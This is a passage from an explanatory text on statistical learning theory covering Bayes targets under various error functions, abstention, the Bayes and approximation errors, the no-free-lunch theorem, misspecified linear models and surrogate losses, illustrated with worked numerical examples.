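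With more than two labels, the costs form a matrix C with an entry C(y, a) for each label y and prediction a. Györfi's general rule predicts the a with the smallest sum of C(y, a) × P(Y = y | x) over y, which need not be the most probable label or the most dangerous one. Suppose a scan has probability 0.6 of being normal, 0.3 of showing a benign growth and 0.1 of showing a malignant one. Correct reports cost 0. Reporting a malignant growth as normal costs 50, and reporting it as benign costs 20. Reporting a normal scan as benign costs 1, and reporting it as malignant costs 4. Reporting a benign growth as normal costs 1, and reporting it as malignant costs 3. The expected costs are 5.3 for "normal", 2.6 for "benign" and 3.3 for "malignant", so the best report is "benign".

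Some practitioners give a rare label extra weight in training even though they will judge the result by the 0-1 error. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that this changes the optimum, using a single input with η slightly below ½. The 0-1 target predicts the negative label there, but a heavier weight on positives makes the optimal prediction positive. The threshold formula gives the same conclusion, since unequal weights move the threshold away from ½, while the rarity of a label does not.

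### Paying to abstain

A predictor may also be allowed to pass a case to a person, which counts as a fixed error r whatever the label. Predicting the most probable label has an expected error of 1 minus its probability. The best policy is therefore to pass the case on when the largest label probability is at most 1 − r, and otherwise to predict the most probable label. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) calls this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who started the formal analysis of the problem in 1957.

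In the four-input example with r = 0.25, the rule abstains at input 2, where the more probable label has probability 0.7, and the average loss falls from 0.175 to 0.1625. With r = 0.15 it also abstains at input 3, and the average loss is 0.125. With two labels, the rule never abstains when r is above ½, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that when r is below ½, applying the rule requires only knowing whether each label's probability exceeds 1 − r, not the probabilities themselves. At most one label can pass this test, and the rule abstains if none does. Each test is a two-label problem with unequal costs.

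Alternatively, we can cap the share of abstentions and not penalise them up to the cap. Chow also solved this version, but it has been studied much less, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). The best policy is to abstain on the least certain inputs until the cap is reached. With a 25% cap in the example, the predictor abstains at input 2 and is wrong on 13.3% of the other cases.

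The table lists the target and its error for each error function. The errors are in different units, so they can't be meaningfully compared between rows.

| Error function | Target at input x | Target at inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Error of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | most probable label | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.175 |
| Squared | conditional mean | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1375 |
| Absolute | conditional median | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.175 |
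| Quantile, α = 0.85 | conditional 0.85-quantile | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.066 |
| Log loss | conditional distribution | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.440 |
| Unequal costs, c = 0.15 | 1 if η(x) ≥ 0.15 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.066 |
| 0-1 with abstention at r = 0.25 | most probable label, or abstain | 0, abstain, 0, 1 | 0.1625 |

The quantile and unequal-cost rows agree because, for predictions of 0 or 1, the quantile loss with α = 0.85 is 0.85 for a miss and 0.15 for a false alarm.

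### The Bayes error and the price of disagreeing with the target

Under the 0-1 error with two labels, the target is wrong at x with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. Averaging over inputs gives

Bayes error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

In the example the Bayes error is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.175. It can also be written as ½ − ½E|2η(X) − 1|, so it is ½ when every label is a fair coin toss and 0 when the inputs determine the labels. Meilă gives telling written English from written Japanese as an example of a problem with a Bayes error of practically zero. She stresses that the Bayes error depends on the problem, through d and D, and not on the model class or learning algorithm. Since η is unknown, estimating the Bayes error from data is a separate problem.

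The excess error of a predictor f also has a simple form. Where f agrees with the target, it adds nothing. Where they disagree, f is wrong with the larger of the two probabilities and the target with the smaller, and the difference is |2η(x) − 1|. Therefore

er(f) − Bayes error = E[|2η(X) − 1|; f(X) ≠ f*(X)],

where the part after the semicolon means that only inputs at which the two differ count. The rule t = 2 differs from the target at input 3 alone, so its excess error is 0.6/4 = 0.15, which matches 0.325 − 0.175. The rule t = 4 differs at input 2 alone, with an excess of 0.4/4 = 0.10. For the unequal costs, Kamalaruban and Williamson use the same formula with |η(x) − c| in place of |2η(x) − 1|.

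By the formula, disagreeing with the target adds little error at inputs where η is close to ½, which are also the inputs where a learner is most likely to disagree with it. The formula also bounds the excess error from estimating η imperfectly. Suppose a learner estimates η by a function g and predicts 1 when g(x) ≥ ½. If its prediction at x differs from the target's, then ½ lies between g(x) and η(x), or equals one of them, so |g(x) − η(x)| ≥ |η(x) − ½|. The excess error is therefore at most 2E|g(X) − η(X)|. Györfi proves a similar bound for any number of labels and any cost matrix.

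The bound can be loose. Suppose g equals η everywhere except at input 3, where it is 0.45 instead of 0.2. The bound is 2 × 0.25/4 = 0.125, but the prediction there is still 0, so the excess error is zero. If g is instead wrong only at input 2, where it is 0.45 instead of 0.7, the bound is again 0.125 and the excess error is 0.10. The 0-1 error depends only on which side of ½ the estimate falls, so good classification can be easier than good estimation of η.

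### What the labels record and what the inputs leave out

The target hypothesis fits the labels as recorded, including any mistakes, as with the undiagnosed patients. Someone who knows the rate of mistakes can correct for them. Suppose that in the four-input example two in five of the 0s are wrongly recorded as 1s and all the 1s are recorded correctly. The recorded label is then 1 with probability η + 0.4(1 − η), which is 0.46, 0.82, 0.52 and 0.94 at the four inputs. The 0-1 target for the recorded labels therefore predicts 0, 1, 1, 1. Since a true probability of ½ corresponds to a recorded probability of 0.7, raising the threshold from ½ to 0.7 recovers the target for the true labels, 0, 1, 0, 1.

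The choice of inputs also matters, because the target can only use the information they contain. If a form leaves out the question that separates inputs 2 and 3, they merge into one input with label probability 0.45. The best prediction there is 0, and the 0-1 Bayes error rises from 0.175 to 0.275. Merging inputs 1 and 3 instead does not change the 0-1 Bayes error, since the target predicts 0 at both, but it raises the lowest possible squared error from 0.1375 to 0.1388.

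A new feature can lower the Bayes error. Suppose that one more question splits the cases at input 2 into two equal halves, one where the label is always 1 and one where it is 1 with probability 0.4. The target now predicts 0 in the second half, and the Bayes error falls to 0.15. An extra feature can never raise it, because a function of the longer input is free to ignore the addition. (A learner with a finite sample may still do worse with more features.)

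The image dataset CIFAR-10 is a practical example of information loss. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) point out in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that the dataset's makers labelled the original photographs and then shrank them. People who see only the small versions are much less certain of the labels, so the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 depends on which version of the images and whose labels we use.

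### Measures that compare whole groups

Some popular measures are not averages of a fixed d over cases. The *balanced error rate* is the average of two error rates, the share of 0s that a predictor labels 1 and the share of 1s that it labels 0. It treats both groups as equally important even if one is tiny. Write p for the overall share of positives, P(Y = 1). A false alarm adds in proportion to 1/(2(1 − p)) and a miss in proportion to 1/(2p), so once we know p, this is a problem with unequal costs. The formula A/(A + B) gives a threshold of exactly p, and the best predictor outputs 1 when η(x) ≥ p. With more than two labels, it outputs the label whose probability at x is largest relative to its overall share. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) describes the same optimum in terms of a reweighted label probability that takes the place of η. Ushio and colleagues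 give the lowest possible balanced error as

½ E[min(η(X)/p, (1 − η(X))/(1 − p))].

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, judges a scoring function by how well it ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here we can find the optimum one pair of inputs at a time. For inputs x and x′, the case "x positive, x′ negative" has a probability proportional to η(x)(1 − η(x′)), and the reverse case has one proportional to η(x′)(1 − η(x)). The first is larger exactly when η(x) > η(x′), so the best scoring function ranks inputs by η, and any increasing function of η does equally well. The highest possible AUC, in the formula that Ushio and colleagues prove, is

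1 − E[min(η(X)(1 − η(X′)), η(X′)(1 − η(X)))] / (2p(1 − p)),

where X and X′ are independent draws of the input.

Both optima depend on p. To see how much, we can make positives rarer in the four-input example by giving input 1 probability 0.88 and each of the others 0.04, while keeping the label probabilities the same.

| | Inputs equally common | Input 1 at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives, p | 0.475 | 0.16 |
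| 0-1 target | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Bayes error (0-1) | 0.175 | 0.112 |
| Best predictor for balanced error | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Lowest balanced error | 0.174 | 0.304 |
| Highest AUC | 0.863 | 0.705 |

The 0-1 target stays the same because η has not changed, but the best predictor for the balanced error now outputs 1 at input 3. The Bayes error falls, while the best balanced error and the best AUC both get worse. An AUC of 0.70 could be poor in the first population and close to the best achievable in the second.

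The threshold p has an advantage when the labels contain mistakes. If 0s and 1s are flipped in the records at fixed rates that add up to less than 1, the recorded label probability is an increasing linear function of η, and the recorded share of positives is the same function of p. An input whose η is above p therefore has a recorded probability above the recorded share. With the faulty records described above, the recorded share is 0.685, and comparing the recorded probabilities with it gives 0, 1, 0, 1 again. We can make this comparison without knowing the flip rates.

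We cannot locate the 0-1 threshold of ½ from the records unless p is ½. In a simulation in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), a method that balances the classes did as well as training on the true labels when the two labels were equally common and the sample was large. With 35% positives, it still did worse however large the sample became.

The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the predictor flags. It equals 2T/(q + p), where T is the probability that the prediction and the label are both 1, q is the probability that the prediction is 1, and p is the probability that the label is 1. Flagging a few more cases with label probability η adds 2η per case to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if η exceeds half the current score. The best threshold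 on η is therefore half the best achievable F1. This threshold is 0.41 when the four inputs are equally common and 0.27 in the population with rare positives.

For measures of this general kind, *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds that the optimal threshold depends on the measure, on p and on how the inputs are distributed within each class. It also notes that the F1 score and the Jaccard index always have the same optimal classifiers. For Yule's coefficient, it gives a case in which no optimal classifier exists.

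Randomising can help with such measures. It never helps under an average of per-example errors when D is known, because mixing two predictions at x gives a weighted average of their expected errors, which cannot be below the smaller one. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) proves that for measures computed from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each class, a random predictor sometimes beats every deterministic one. For example, when the measure is the larger of the two class error rates and the four inputs are equally common, the best deterministic function is 0, 1, 0, 1, which scores 0.190. Predicting 1 at input 2 only 93.6% of the time makes both rates 0.181, which lowers the score to 0.181.

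### Choosing an error function

It is safer to decide which quantity the user needs, and then choose an error function whose target is that quantity, than to start from a familiar error function. A courier who wants to know the total time for many deliveries needs means, because the expected total is the sum of the means. A hundred deliveries to the address above take about 620 days in total, but a forecast that adds up medians would give 300. A customer who must not be late needs a high quantile of the delivery time. Someone who has to make one choice with known costs needs to know only whether η is above or below the threshold.

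If the costs are unknown or differ between users, the log loss or the squared error is the better choice, since its target is η. From η, each user can find the best action for their own costs. In the example, the same four values of η give the actions 0, 1, 0, 1 for equal costs and 0, 1, 1, 1 for c = 0.15. However, the learner then has to estimate η everywhere, even where this makes no difference to any decision. The theory of surrogates describes how a predictor trained on one error function performs under another.

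*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatch can mislead. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the conditional mean. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Average error | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
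|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Absolute, relative to the outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Absolute, relative to the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician does best only under the squared error, whose target is the mean. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge but adapts the forecast to each error function, does at least as well as the others in every row. Under the absolute error this forecaster reports the median, which is a little under half the mean, and has an average error of 0.86. Under the error relative to the outcome, no positive forecast is best, because a smaller one is always better, and a forecast of nearly zero has an average error of 1.00. This relative error is common in business. In a 2006 survey that Gneiting cites, 45% of the respondents used it and 6% used the squared error.

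Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the error function in advance or name the quantity they want. Some quantities, such as the conditional value-at-risk (in finance, roughly the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases), are not in general the unique minimiser of the expected value of any error function. We therefore cannot use an average score to decide which of two forecasts of such a quantity is better.

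The clearest sign of a wrong error function is a constant prediction that beats an informed one, as in Gneiting's table. This can also happen when a label is rare. If one transaction in two hundred is fraudulent and no transaction has a probability of fraud above ½, the target hypothesis for the 0-1 error never flags anything. A better learner would not help, because never flagging is already optimal for that error. The remedy is an error function that penalises missed fraud more than false alarms.

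A poorly chosen error function can also become apparent once a predictor is in use. If staff who see the predictions keep overruling them in the same direction, the threshold probably does not reflect how serious each kind of error is for them. If individual forecasts are reasonable but their total is regularly too low, the error function probably makes the median the target when the user needs the mean.

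## Restricting the hypothesis class and finding its best member

Restricting a learner to a class F, such as the threshold rules, can raise the lowest achievable error, so the restriction needs a reason.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

One reason to restrict the hypothesis class is that no learner can do well on every problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this in *Understanding Machine Learning* for two labels and the 0-1 error. For any learning algorithm A and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution D under which some function has a generalisation error of 0, but the hypothesis that A returns has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

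The proof takes 2n inputs, makes them equally likely, and considers every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. In each case the inputs determine the labels, so there is no noise.

1. A sample of n pairs contains at most n different inputs, so at least half of the 2n inputs do not appear in it.
2. Fix an input v outside the sample, and sort the labellings into pairs that differ only at v. The two labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so A makes the same prediction at v for both. It is right for one and wrong for the other.
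3. On average over all labellings, A is therefore wrong at v half the time. Since this holds for at least half of the inputs, A's average error is at least 1/4.
4. At least one labelling must have an expected error as large as the average, so A has an expected error of at least 1/4 on it.
5. Let p be the probability that A's error on this labelling is at least 1/8. Since no error exceeds 1, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can only reach 1/4 if p is at least 1/7.

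The argument shows that a bad distribution exists without constructing it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a similar theorem in the same way, with 1/10 in place of both 1/7 and 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) contains a computer-checked version of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's proof.

Suppose a bank's application form has twenty yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, so the theorem applies to any sample of fewer than 524,288 past loans. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, the 1/4 in step 4 becomes 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 10,000 loans, some distribution gives the bank's learner an expected error of at least 0.495, hardly better than tossing a coin. If the set of inputs is infinite, the theorem applies to every sample size, so the class of all functions is not learnable in Valiant's sense.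 The four-input example does not have this problem, because a moderately large sample will contain every input many times.

David Wolpert had earlier proved theorems of this kind about averages. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates them with eight possible learning situations. Every algorithm has an error of 0 in one of them, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in the last, so its expected error is 1/2 if the eight are equally likely. The same is true in the four-input example if a learner sees the label of one input and has to predict the other three, and all eight labellings of those three are equally likely.

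How much this result matters depends on whether it is reasonable to treat all labellings as equally likely. Treating them this way assumes that a fair coin decides each label, in which case the labels in the sample carry no information about the others and learning fails. Wolpert argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely it is aligned with the target functions that occur in the real world. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem does not assume that all labellings are equally likely, since it uses the average over labellings only to show that a bad labelling exists. But it rules out only a guarantee that covers every distribution, and does not imply that a learner will do badly on the distributions it meets.

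The bad distributions remain after restricting the class, but the guarantee becomes weaker. The learner's error should be close to that of the best member of F, whose own error may be large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore describe choosing F as a way to express prior knowledge, namely the belief that some member of F has a small error.

### Other reasons to fix a class

Even with plenty of data, a learner has to be able to search the class. The bank's form allows 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different rules, too many for any computer to compare one by one. By contrast, finding the linear function with the smallest squared error on a sample only requires solving a system of linear equations. Sometimes a class larger than F is easier to search. An *improper learner* may return a function outside F, but we still judge it against the best member of F.

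People also restrict the class so that they can understand the result. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for keeping a linear model known to fit imperfectly. A variable may have natural units that the analyst does not want to transform, or a scientific theory may prescribe the form of the equation. The main aim may be to find out which variables matter, and the variables that would improve the fit may be missing from the data. The paper also warns that searching for a better model by trying many transformations and variables on the same data undermines the statistical inferences that follow.

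Finally, the law or a fairness policy may exclude some rules. If a lender may not use an applicant's sex, F contains only functions that make the same prediction for two applicants who differ only in sex. A regulator might also require that a better credit score never turns an approval into a refusal. If the inputs 1 to 4 are bands of credit score and the prediction 1 leads to an approval, the regulator allows exactly the five threshold rules. Some requirements, such as approving two groups at equal rates, make the class depend on D, because a rule's approval rates depend on how the inputs are distributed in each group.

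### The best-in-class hypothesis and the approximation error

The *approximation error* is the amount by which the error of the best-in-class hypothesis exceeds the Bayes error. With the four inputs equally common, it is the gap of 0.10 between the rule t = 4 (0.275) and the target (0.175). (Some authors, including Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, use "approximation error" for the whole 0.275.)

We can find the target one input at a time, but finding the best member of F means accepting errors at some inputs to avoid errors at others. Under the 0-1 error, as before, disagreeing with the target at x adds the frequency of x times |2η(x) − 1| to a rule's excess error. The table gives these amounts for equally common inputs and for the frequencies 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2.

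| Input | η | Target | Cost of disagreeing, equal frequencies | Cost of disagreeing, frequencies 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

No threshold rule can match the target at both input 2 and input 3. The rule t = 4 disagrees with the target only at input 2, and t = 2 only at input 3. The other three rules each disagree with it at two inputs, including input 2 or input 3, so each is worse than t = 4 or t = 2. With equal frequencies, disagreeing at input 2 adds less error, so t = 4 is best. With the other frequencies, disagreeing at input 3 adds less error, so t = 2 is best, with an error of 0.29 against a Bayes error of 0.23. The target is 0, 1, 0, 1 in both cases, because the label probabilities have not changed.

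In general, t = 4 is the best threshold rule if input 2 is less than 1.5 times as common as input 3, and t = 2 is best if input 2 is more than 1.5 times as common. The frequencies of inputs 1 and 4 don't affect this choice.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the input frequencies that does not change the label probabilities for each input. It never makes a target hypothesis suboptimal, but if F does not contain a target, it can change which member of F is best, as it did in the loss table.

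The approximation error also depends on the error function. If a false alarm has error c = 0.15 and a miss has error 1 − c, the target is the threshold rule t = 2, so the approximation error is zero whatever the input frequencies. More generally, the target is a threshold rule whenever c is at most 0.2 or more than 0.7, so restricting the class to threshold rules can increase the error only for values of c in between.

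### The best linear predictor is a projection

For linear functions and the squared error, there is a formula for the best member of F. Suppose F contains all functions of the form a + bx. Its members' errors are

er = E[(Y − a − bX)²].

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions:

E[Y − a − bX] = 0 and E[X(Y − a − bX)] = 0.

Their solution is b = cov(X, Y)/var(X) and a = E[Y] − b·E[X]. With several inputs, let x be the column of their values together with a constant 1. The best coefficients are β = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xY], provided E[xxᵀ] has an inverse.

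This solution has a geometric meaning. Treat each function of x as a point, and let the squared distance between f and g be E[(f(X) − g(X))²]. Under the squared error, the excess error of a function is its squared distance from the target m, the conditional mean. The best linear predictor is therefore the linear function closest to m. The two conditions say that what is left of Y after subtracting the best line has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X. Geometrically, the line from m to the best linear predictor meets the set of linear functions at a right angle, so the best linear predictor is the *projection* of m onto that set. Pythagoras's theorem then splits the error of any linear function g into three parts:

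er(g) = E[var(Y | X)] + (distance from m to the best line)² + (distance from the best line to g)².

These are the Bayes error, the approximation error, and the amount that g adds by not being the best line.

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, works through an example in which y = x² + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of x. If x is uniform on (−1, 1), then cov(x, x²) = E[x³] = 0, so the best line is the constant E[x²] = 1/3. If x is uniform on (0, 1) instead, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 and the variance of x is also 1/12, so the best line has slope 1 and intercept 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

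| x uniform on | Best line | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1/3 | 0.0889 |
| (0, 1) | −1/6 + x | 0.0056 |
| (−1, 0) | −1/6 − x | 0.0056 |

The target is x² in every row, and the Bayes error is 1. Halving the range of x divides the approximation error by 16, because a short piece of a curve is almost straight. A model can therefore look correct on data that cover a narrow range of inputs. If someone fits the line −1/6 + x to data from (0, 1) and then uses it on (−1, 1), its excess error rises from 0.0056 to 0.672, while the best line for the wider range has an excess error of 0.0889.

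We can easily assume linearity without noticing. We can always write y = a + bx + e with e uncorrelated with x, because the best line's error has this property. The usual linear model makes the stronger assumption that e has mean zero at every x. In the example on (−1, 1), e is uncorrelated with x, but its mean is −1/3 at x = 0 and close to 2/3 near the ends. Ding credits the distinction to a 1981 paper by David Freedman.

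### Why two correct studies can disagree

Three research teams could study the same curve, y = x² + noise, with very large samples and no calculation errors, and still reach different conclusions about how y changes with x. A team with inputs between 0 and 1 would report that y rises by one unit per unit of x. A team with inputs between −1 and 0 would report that it falls by one unit, and a team with inputs across the full range from −1 to 1 would find no linear relationship.

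Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the coefficients of the best linear predictor depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear. Two studies with different input distributions can therefore fit the same model to the same variables and estimate different slopes without contradicting each other. Researchers who combine such studies in a meta-analysis may attribute the differences to variation in the effect itself. It is easy to see whether the studies covered different ranges of a single input, but with many inputs it can be almost impossible to work out how differences in distribution affected the slopes, particularly if the studies only report summaries of each variable on its own.

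The same thing can happen within a single study. Berk and colleagues imagine an industry in which pay depends on education in the same nonlinear way for men and women, but the distribution of education differs between them. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes because of the different distributions, but may conclude that employers reward women's education differently from men's. Berk and colleagues also point out that, in trials, a subsidy for higher education may appear to affect income differently in two places only because people there had different levels of education to begin with.

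### When the two optima coincide

If F contains a target hypothesis, that target is also a best-in-class hypothesis for every input distribution. If F is the class of linear functions and the loss is squared error, this only requires the conditional mean to be linear in the inputs. The noise need not be normal or have constant variance. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) generalise this idea in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, where they call a quantity computed from a fitted model, such as its slope, well specified if it does not change when the input distribution changes.

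The optima can also coincide by luck. If input 3 never occurs, the rule t = 2 agrees with the target at every input that does occur, so the approximation error is zero. The error becomes positive once input 3 starts to occur.

Whether F contains the target depends on the error function. Suppose the label probabilities are 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The target under the 0-1 error is then 0, 1, 1, 1, which is a threshold rule. The target under the squared error is the label probabilities themselves, which no threshold rule equals. The five threshold rules in F therefore have zero approximation error under the 0-1 error and a positive one under the squared error.

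*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several easily confused assumptions about how F relates to D. The following table gives an example of each, using equally common inputs, threshold rules and the 0-1 error.

| Assumption | η at inputs 1 to 4 | Bayes error | Lowest error in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisable: a member of F makes no errors | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
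| F contains a target, but labels may be noisy | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Inputs determine labels, but by a function outside F | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agnostic: no assumption | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

A problem with noise-free labels is not necessarily realisable, and assuming that it is is the most common mistake. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where a detailed enough scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, but the rule that connects the scan to the answer may be too complicated for the chosen class. Even when the class contains a target, its best member can make errors, since a target can be wrong 17.5% of the time, as in the table. The agnostic setting only leaves out assumptions, so it includes all the other cases in the table and does not imply that F fits badly.

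When the inputs determine the labels, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen. If four inputs are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, a learner that has seen each input once can predict without error, while the best threshold rule is wrong a quarter of the time. This learner is improper, because the function it memorises is not in F. The algorithm of Ben-David and colleagues combines memorisation with empirical risk minimisation, and for some classes it needs far fewer examples than the agnostic setting requires.

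### No best member, or several

An infinite class may have no best member. Suppose x is 0 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when x is greater than 0. Let F consist of all rules of the form "predict 1 if x ≥ t". With t = 0, the rule is wrong at x = 0, so its error is 1/2. With t between 0 and 1, it is wrong for inputs between 0 and t, and its error is t/2. We can make this as small as we like by lowering t towards 0, but no rule in F has an error of 0. Adding the rules "predict 1 if x > t" gives the class a best member, since the new rule with t = 0 has an error of 0.

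Unlimited weights can have the same effect. Suppose a model predicts the probability 1/(1 + e^(−bx)) for label 1, we score it with the log loss, and the label is always 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. Every increase in b then lowers the error, so no value of b is best. If we limit the size of b, there is a best value.

When F has no best member, we define the approximation error using the greatest lower bound on the errors of its members. In the threshold example, this bound and the Bayes error are both 0, so the approximation error is 0 even though F contains no target.

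F can also have several best members. In the four-input example, suppose the inputs have probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25. Input 2 is then exactly 1.5 times as common as input 3, and t = 2 and t = 4 both have an error of 0.30. These two rules give different predictions at inputs 2 and 3, which together make up half of all cases. A tiny change in the input frequencies could therefore determine whether an applicant in one of those bands is accepted or refused, while barely changing the lowest error in F.

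Such ties cannot happen with linear functions under the squared error. If two functions g and h had the same error, their average would have an error lower by ¼E[(g(X) − h(X))²], and the average of two linear functions is also linear. The best linear predictor is therefore unique, except on inputs that have probability zero. Its coefficients may not be unique, as in the example of heights recorded in both metres and inches. For unique coefficients, Berk and colleagues require that no input is an exact linear function of the others and that the variables have finite variances.

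### Changing the class or the sample

If the approximation error is too large, we can choose a larger class. Decision trees that apply two yes-or-no tests to each input can represent all sixteen functions in the four-input example. The first test checks whether x is at least 3, and the second separates 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The best tree in this class is therefore the target. Enlarging F never raises the lowest error in F, but a learner with a limited sample is more likely to pick a poor member of a larger class.

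Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set an exercise on this trade-off that compares two algorithms for predicting heart attacks. One chooses a rectangle of values for blood pressure and body-mass index. The other also uses age, physical activity and income. If the sides of a rectangle can be as long as we like, the class with five measurements includes every rule in the class with two, so its best member is at least as good. With records of only a few dozen patients, the algorithm with two measurements may still make better predictions.

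Adding a feature is a more selective way to enlarge the class. In the example y = x² + noise, the linear functions of x and x² include the target, so the approximation error is zero for every distribution of x. In the four-input example, we could add a feature that is 1 when x is even and 0 when it is odd, and predict 1 when this feature is 1. Both features are calculated from x, so unlike the answer to a new question on the form, they cannot change the Bayes error. (If x is a credit score, the regulator would reject the rule based on even numbers, because it approves band 2 and refuses band 3.)

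If the class has to stay as it is, we can at least find its best member for the right population. Suppose that in the training data the four inputs are equally common, but the bank's future applicants will have frequencies 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. We give each training example a weight equal to the future frequency of its input divided by its training frequency. The weights are 0.4, 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The expected weighted error of t = 2 on the training data is

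(0.4 × 0.1 + 2.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1)/4 = 0.29,

which is its error among future applicants. The same calculation for t = 4 gives 0.47, so a learner using the weights will prefer t = 2 if the sample is large enough. To estimate the weights, the bank needs to know what future applicants look like, but it does not need to know whether they repay. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur in the training data. It is also no remedy if the label probabilities have changed.

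### Signs of a badly chosen class

For numerical predictions, the classic check is to plot the residuals (the labels minus the predictions) against each input. If a linear model is adequate, the residuals should average about zero at every input value. In the example on (−1, 1), the residuals from the best line are mostly negative in the middle and mostly positive at the ends. Ding simulates 200 cases with two inputs and plots the residuals from a linear fit. When the label depends on the squares of the inputs, the plots show a curve. With many inputs, Ding suggests plotting the residuals against the predictions.

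Another check is to weight the data differently and see whether the best-in-class hypothesis changes. In the four-input example, weighting input 2 more heavily switches the best threshold rule from t = 4 to t = 2, which would not happen if F contained the target. Buja and colleagues applied this idea to data on homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. They fitted a linear model several times, each time giving more weight to tracts near a different value of one input. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative when tracts with low percentages got more weight and positive when tracts with high percentages did. The unweighted fit gives a single coefficient, which does not show this change of sign.

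A coefficient that stays constant under these weights does not prove that the model is right, since other weights might have changed it. Residual plots can also fail to reveal a wrong model. In their earlier paper, Buja and colleagues cite a result by Enno Mammen which implies that, in models with many inputs, the residuals tend to look as the model assumes, whatever the true distribution of the errors. A class can therefore pass these checks and still have a large approximation error.

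## Training on a substitute error function

Once the error function and the class are chosen, the learner has to find a good member of the class. A program can try all five threshold rules and keep the best one. But a linear rule for a bank's twenty-question form has a weight for every answer, so there are infinitely many candidates. Programs usually search such a class by changing the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the error.

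The 0-1 error doesn't show this kind of search which way to move, because most small changes to a parameter leave the error the same. In the four-input example, the rule "predict 1 if bx ≥ ½" with b = 0.19 predicts 1 at inputs 3 and 4. This is the threshold rule t = 3, which has an error of 0.425. Raising b to 0.20 or lowering it to 0.18 changes no prediction, so the error stays the same. When b falls below 1/6, the prediction at input 3 changes to 0 and the error drops at once to 0.275. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, describe the 0-1 error as flat almost everywhere for this reason. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, note that it is neither convex nor continuous, and that minimising it is often infeasible at the scale of practical problems.

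Most learners therefore train on a *surrogate*, an error function that is easier to minimise, in the hope that the resulting hypothesis also has a small 0-1 error.

### Scores and margins

The usual surrogates apply to a numerical score s(x) instead of a prediction. With the labels written as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a score of at least zero means the prediction +1, and a negative score means −1. The *margin* is m = y·s(x), the label times the score. A wrong prediction has a negative or zero margin, and a correct prediction with a score far from zero has a large positive margin.

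| Surrogate | Value at margin m | Best score at x | Extra cost of the wrong sign at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | max(0, 1 − m) | +1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | \|2η − 1\| |
| Squared error | (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | (2η − 1)² |
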